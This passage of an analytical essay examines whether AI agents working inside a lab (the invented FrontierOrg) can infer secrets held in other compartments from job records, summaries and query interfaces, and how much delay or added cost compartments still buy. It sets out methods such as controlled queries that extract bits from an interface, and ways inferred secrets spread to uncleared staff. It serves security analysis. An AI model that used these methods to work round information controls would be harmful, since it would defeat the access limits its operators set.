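The usual reply is to keep decoys out of the material agents need for their work. FrontierOrg could promise its agents that everything in their approved search tools is true to the best of its knowledge, and tell them openly that false files exist elsewhere. An alarm would then show that an agent had gone outside its task, and agents doing their assigned work would not rely on false information. This answers the objection fairly well for thieves and for agents that search where they shouldn't. But an agent that infers ALPINE's recipe from approved summaries and tickets would never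 encounter a decoy. FrontierOrg could mislead that agent only by putting false information in the approved tools, which would break its promise.

FrontierOrg could still make some true fragments less informative without lying to anyone. The agent put the probability that the recipe weights texts by difficulty at 69 per cent before it saw ALPINE's request for storage, and at 93 per cent afterwards. If every training team had to request the same storage, even if it didn't need it, the request would be equally likely whether or not the recipe used weighting, and the estimate would stay at 69 per cent. The company could announce the rule, since it works even on readers who know about it. The teams would also have to write files of the same size on the same schedule, which would be cheap for files of 40 gigabytes. Otherwise readers could tell from the scheduler which teams were using the space.

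## Does strong inference defeat compartments?

A rule that every team must request the same storage would remove one of SUMMIT's clues. Its agent would still have the summary, the job records and the published literature, and FrontierOrg cannot make every useful document uninformative. This suggests a general argument against protecting research secrets by limiting what agents can read:

1. A compartment protects a secret only if what an agent sees, joined to what it already knows, does not settle the secret.
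2. Useful work requires fragments related to the secret.
3. A capable agent extracts most of what the fragments imply and can test its guesses.
4. What the agent infers reaches someone without clearance.

Therefore, compartments built on limiting what agents see fail.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because fragments can be related to a secret without determining it. In the earlier example, the literature, the summary and the job records removed 10 of the recipe's 15 bits of uncertainty, so an agent that extracted everything from them would still have 32 candidates. The conclusion would hold only if the agent's tests supplied the other 5 bits or its work required fragments that reveal more. Whether either happens depends on the secret, the price of a test and the time available.

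### Delay is a kind of protection

Laboratories use secrecy mostly to gain time, but the first premise treats protection as all or nothing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Suppose rivals would find ALPINE's recipe on their own in 12 months, and SUMMIT's agent needs nine months to work it out from fragments. The compartment would then keep the recipe from the agent for three quarters of its useful life, even though the agent eventually works it out. Added cost can also protect a secret if working it out costs more than the secret is worth.

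Stronger AI shortens the time an agent needs to infer a secret, but it also shortens the secret's useful life by speeding up rivals' own research. If only inference sped up, from nine months to a week, the compartment would protect the secret for one week out of 52. If inference and independent discovery both became ten times faster, the agent would need about four weeks out of a useful life of about five, and the protected share would not change.

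Inferring a secret from fragments will probably speed up more than discovering it independently. Combining fragments is mostly reading and reasoning, which improve with each generation of models, while discovering a training method takes experiments, which need chips. The exception is when the agent also needs large experiments to choose between its guesses.

### How long inside knowledge stays ahead

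In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck asked how far ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful to him as the private information he would get from a job at a leading AI company. His median guess was 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

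This figure probably understates how long a recipe like ALPINE's would stay valuable. Buck was judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, and for that purpose he ranks algorithms and architectures as historically the least important kind of inside knowledge. A company trying to train cheaper models would rank them much higher. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks, so a rival without such contacts would be further behind. Finally, the imagined job would not give him access to everything. He notes that companies have some compartments, and guesses that a technical job closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

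Some individual secrets have lasted longer. By Buck's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, and it finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. DeepSeek previewed R1 within weeks of the o1 announcement, so the method may have been much easier to keep secret before the product appeared.

The range is similar in other industries. Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms in the 1980s and found that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

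In AI, capabilities spread at least that fast. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, because models that run on a personal computer follow the best ones closely. But this measures what models can do, and Buck notes that distillation probably makes open models look closer in technique than they are. A commenter on Buck's post had the impression that laboratories have kept many trade secrets from public research, and that these spread between laboratories much more than to open-source developers. The commenter could not reconcile this with the small gap between open and closed models, and suggested that distillation might explain the gap or that the secrets might not matter much.

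A few months to a year seems a reasonable guess for many insights, though the time varies widely. If an agent needed a month to infer one of them, the compartment would have protected it for only a small part of that period.

### Results without causes

Dr. Chen needs to know which data to collect, but not why some data work better than others. ALPINE could therefore give her an interface that takes eight possible mixes of data and returns only the number of the best one. With eight possible replies, each answer carries at most 3 bits. It would usually reveal less than that about the recipe, because the choice also depends on the quality of the texts.

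Results are still evidence about their causes. SUMMIT's agent could run controlled experiments on ALPINE's recipe, at ALPINE's expense, by submitting mixes that differ only in difficulty and then mixes that differ only in length. If each result revealed 2 bits, five well-chosen submissions could supply the 10 bits that the literature leaves open.

Outsiders allegedly question commercial models in much the same way. Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn what makes it work so well. Such campaigns are a form of distillation. The equivalent in SUMMIT would be a small model that predicts the recipe's saving for any mix of data. That model would help Dr. Chen choose texts, but nobody could use it to train a large model more cheaply.

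ALPINE can also limit the number of questions and accept only mixes that SUMMIT could realistically collect. Dr. Chen's work would still require some fragments, so the second premise still holds, but ALPINE would have much more control over how revealing they were. Dr. Chen would lose the explanation that lets her judge untested kinds of data.

For some jobs this loss is too great. An interface suits people who use a method better than people who improve it. A researcher designing the successor to ALPINE's recipe, for example, has to understand why the current one works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge a related problem at level 5, where nobody may work in two top compartments although AI researchers often need to integrate insights from several areas.

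### Values that only trials can find

One objection to the third premise is that some secrets are facts nobody could deduce, because the laboratory itself found them only by trying things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. In a later note, Epoch AI reports the same pattern at other laboratories.

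The same gap appears at DeepSeek. The company reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model that preceded R1. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time to see whether it matters. Outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, although that hardware also served other purposes.

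An agent that infers a recipe has skipped these experiments and may be wrong without knowing it. Another reader of Buck's post argued that people learn less from passive access to a laboratory's information than from running their own experiments. Agents have so far been better at naming ideas than at building versions that work as well as the original.

One reply is that the original search was expensive because the laboratory didn't know where to look. Epoch AI argues that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. With a fragment that rules out half the options, the competitor can skip the experiments that would have tested them.

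The second reply is that a guess can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong. Suppose ALPINE's saving is worth $200 million to a rival and a test costs $5 million. The test is worthwhile if the guess has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being right, so the rival could reasonably test a reconstruction that is wrong 39 times out of 41. If only a $150 million training run could confirm the guess, the chance would have to exceed 75 per cent. The objection therefore applies mainly to secrets that are expensive to test, and has little force for those that a small run can confirm.

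Unlike the rival, SUMMIT's agent has no $5 million to spend. It could still write down the guess, and someone with more chips could test it.

### Who can review the output?

FrontierOrg could review what its agents write before anyone in SUMMIT reads it, since an inference that never leaves the agent's session harms nobody. But a reviewer has to know the secret to recognise it. A recommendation to favour texts that the model currently predicts badly would look like ordinary advice to someone outside ALPINE.

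FrontierOrg could solve this by clearing a few reviewers for ALPINE. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that probably only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key implementation details of a breakthrough, though more need the basic idea. Adding three reviewers to a group of that size would add little risk.

The difficulty grows with the number of compartments. If FrontierOrg had 20, somebody would have to compare each of SUMMIT's plans with the secrets of the other 19. A reviewer cleared for all of them would know more than almost anyone else in the company and would be the best person for a spy to recruit. With separate reviewers, each plan would need 19 approvals. A model like the checker described earlier could do most of the checking, but it would need access to all the secrets.

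The fourth premise also leaves out a step, because SUMMIT's staff are not FrontierOrg's rivals. Suppose 30 people have access to ALPINE, and an agent's plan allows another 40 in SUMMIT to guess the idea. No competitor has learned it yet, but the number of people who could give it away has risen from 30 to 70. The newcomers don't know the idea is secret and have signed no agreement about ALPINE, so they may mention it at a conference as their own team's hunch. This matters even if everyone in SUMMIT is loyal, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered leaks and spying through people the most important category of threat. The compartment still keeps the secret from most of the world, but its access list no longer includes everyone who knows it.

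### Four kinds of secret

The argument is much stronger for some secrets than for others.

| Kind of secret | What inference can recover | What it usually can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| A compact idea | The idea and its likely purpose | Proof that it works at full scale |
| A set of tuned values | Plausible ranges, from published rules and job records | The exact values and how they interact |
| A large engineered system | Its purpose, main parts and rough performance | Its code and the many small repairs in it |
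| A record of what failed | Signs that a team abandoned something | What the team tried and why it failed |

A compact idea, such as weighting texts by prediction error, is the easiest to infer because it takes few bits to pick out from the literature and a small experiment can often support it. The fragments may even include the missing evidence that the idea works, since a move to 20,000 chips suggests that somebody found it did.

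In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives a reason for optimism about such secrets. Several people at quantitative trading firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their secrets. This is good evidence, though second-hand, that people can be persuaded not to talk. It provides little evidence about whether an agent inside one of those firms could work out another team's strategy from that team's paperwork.

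Tuned values are harder to infer, because published rules give only rough estimates and errors in several settings can add up. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide indirect evidence that such details matter. They compared 809 language models and found large differences in efficiency that neither the developer nor the release period explained. A model at the 90th percentile used its computing power 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. So even a company that knows all its own techniques can get very uneven results from them. However, some of the spread comes from models built for special purposes, so it doesn't reflect tuning alone.

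An agent may not need the exact values. If every learning rate within 20 per cent of ALPINE's gives nearly the same saving, a rough estimate is enough. Tuned values are hard to infer only when performance falls sharply on either side of them.

An agent can infer the plan of a large engineered system, such as a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines, but not its code. It would have to write its own version and find the same faults the original engineers found. The system is therefore protected mainly by the labour of rebuilding it, and agents are making that labour easier. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed as researchers but handled all the engineering. This protection may weaken faster than the others, even if agents get no better at inference.

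The record of failed experiments is the hardest to reconstruct. Tickets and summaries mostly describe what a team is doing, and a job that stops after two days might have failed, finished early or lost its place in the queue. The record is valuable because a rival could use it to decide which experiments to skip. If ALPINE had explored nine dead ends at $5 million each, a rival who knew about them could save up to $45 million.

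An agent that has inferred the successful recipe can copy it without most of that record. The failures can still help it choose among many plausible ideas when designing the next recipe. They can also mislead it, because an idea that failed in a small run or because of a programming error might have worked under other conditions.

### If rivals can guess it too

If FrontierOrg's agent can infer ALPINE's idea from public hints alone, rivals with similar models can read the same papers, so stricter compartments at FrontierOrg would not keep the idea from them. If the agent also needs the summary and the job records, which rivals don't have, the idea is still safe from them unless something leaks. In both cases, the agent's inference does not seem to make the idea more vulnerable to rivals.

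This dilemma is a good reason to stop guarding ideas that anybody could guess, but it doesn't show that the remaining ideas are safe. If only someone with inside fragments can work out an idea, FrontierOrg's own agent is the reader most likely to do so, and a thief who steals the agent's notes doesn't need the fragments.

Most real cases would fall between the two. In FrontierOrg's invented test, the agent named the idea in 10 per cent of sessions without fragments and 60 per cent of sessions with both fragments. A rival with the same model and no fragments could expect to name the idea in about 10 per cent of sessions, and it would not know which of its guesses was right.

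A rival that could infer the idea might still never do so, because it would have to ask the right question, pick the idea out of many others and pay to test it. Another Epoch AI article considers whether companies with few chips can out-think richer ones. Testing whether a method still works at larger scale often takes many chips, which favours the richer companies, although scarcity may push the others towards risky ideas that save a great deal of computing power, and DeepSeek has produced influential methods. FrontierOrg should therefore expect its best-funded rivals to pose the greatest threat of independent discovery.

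The dilemma also assumes that rivals have similar models, which may not remain true. Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term as competition pushes companies to release models quickly. The advantage could later grow again if one company's AI systems speed up its research so much that it feels less pressure to release them. That company's internal agents might then infer things that no outside model could, just when its secrets were most valuable.

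Laboratories can also misjudge what their rivals know. The Chinchilla scaling laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, so a compartment at any one of the three laboratories would have hidden little from the other two. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method behind reasoning models. A laboratory that misjudges its rivals may guard what they already know or be careless with something only it knows.

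FrontierOrg could check its impression by giving the best publicly available model only public hints about each secret. It would have to repeat the test as models improved. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after somebody has first shown it to be possible, thanks to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and wider know-how. More actors then have a reason to acquire it. If the same is true of the methods behind a capability, many outsiders may be able to infer next year a secret that only an insider could infer this year.

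### The price of strict secrecy

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues for strict secrecy. He expected that American laboratories, if they could keep their algorithmic secrets, would have an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times more computing power. He accepts that tighter security would slow research, but argues that America would do better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep its advantage than to lose it entirely to theft. He calls the situation a tragedy of the commons because no company wants to accept a 10 per cent slowdown while its competitors don't. He also thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would not.

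Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that secrets matter less than this at the frontier. For models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release period and developer. Training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic progress shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5.

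Proprietary techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. On these figures, a rival that stole ALPINE's recipe but had few chips would probably not reach the frontier, though it might build good small models cheaply.

The study may understate the value of secrets. A technique that lets a company train reliably on far more chips would appear in the study's results as extra computing power, not as a secret. The data also end soon after R1 appeared, so they include few models trained to reason as R1 was. But the study may also overstate the value of secrets, because the developer effects include good datasets and help from stronger teacher models as well as secret methods.

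The longer the lead from private knowledge, the proportionally less strict secrecy has to extend it to make up for slower research. On a rough calculation, a 10 per cent slowdown loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. To offset that, secrecy would have to lengthen Buck's 2.5-month lead by about half, but a ten-month lead, as with o1, by only about an eighth. The 10 per cent is Aschenbrenner's illustration, and nobody has measured the real slowdown.

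His comparison also assumes that strict security would save the whole advantage and weak security would lose all of it. The second assumption seems too pessimistic, since OpenAI appears to have kept o1 secret for ten months at a time when he rated laboratories' security as little better than a random start-up's. The first is also open to doubt, because a laboratory might accept the entire slowdown from strict security and its agents might still infer its compact ideas.

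The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the burden. Strong inference reduces the benefit of those measures for a compact idea that a cheap experiment can confirm, while the burden stays the same. It reduces their benefit much less for sensitive settings and records of failure, which agents would struggle to infer even from many fragments.
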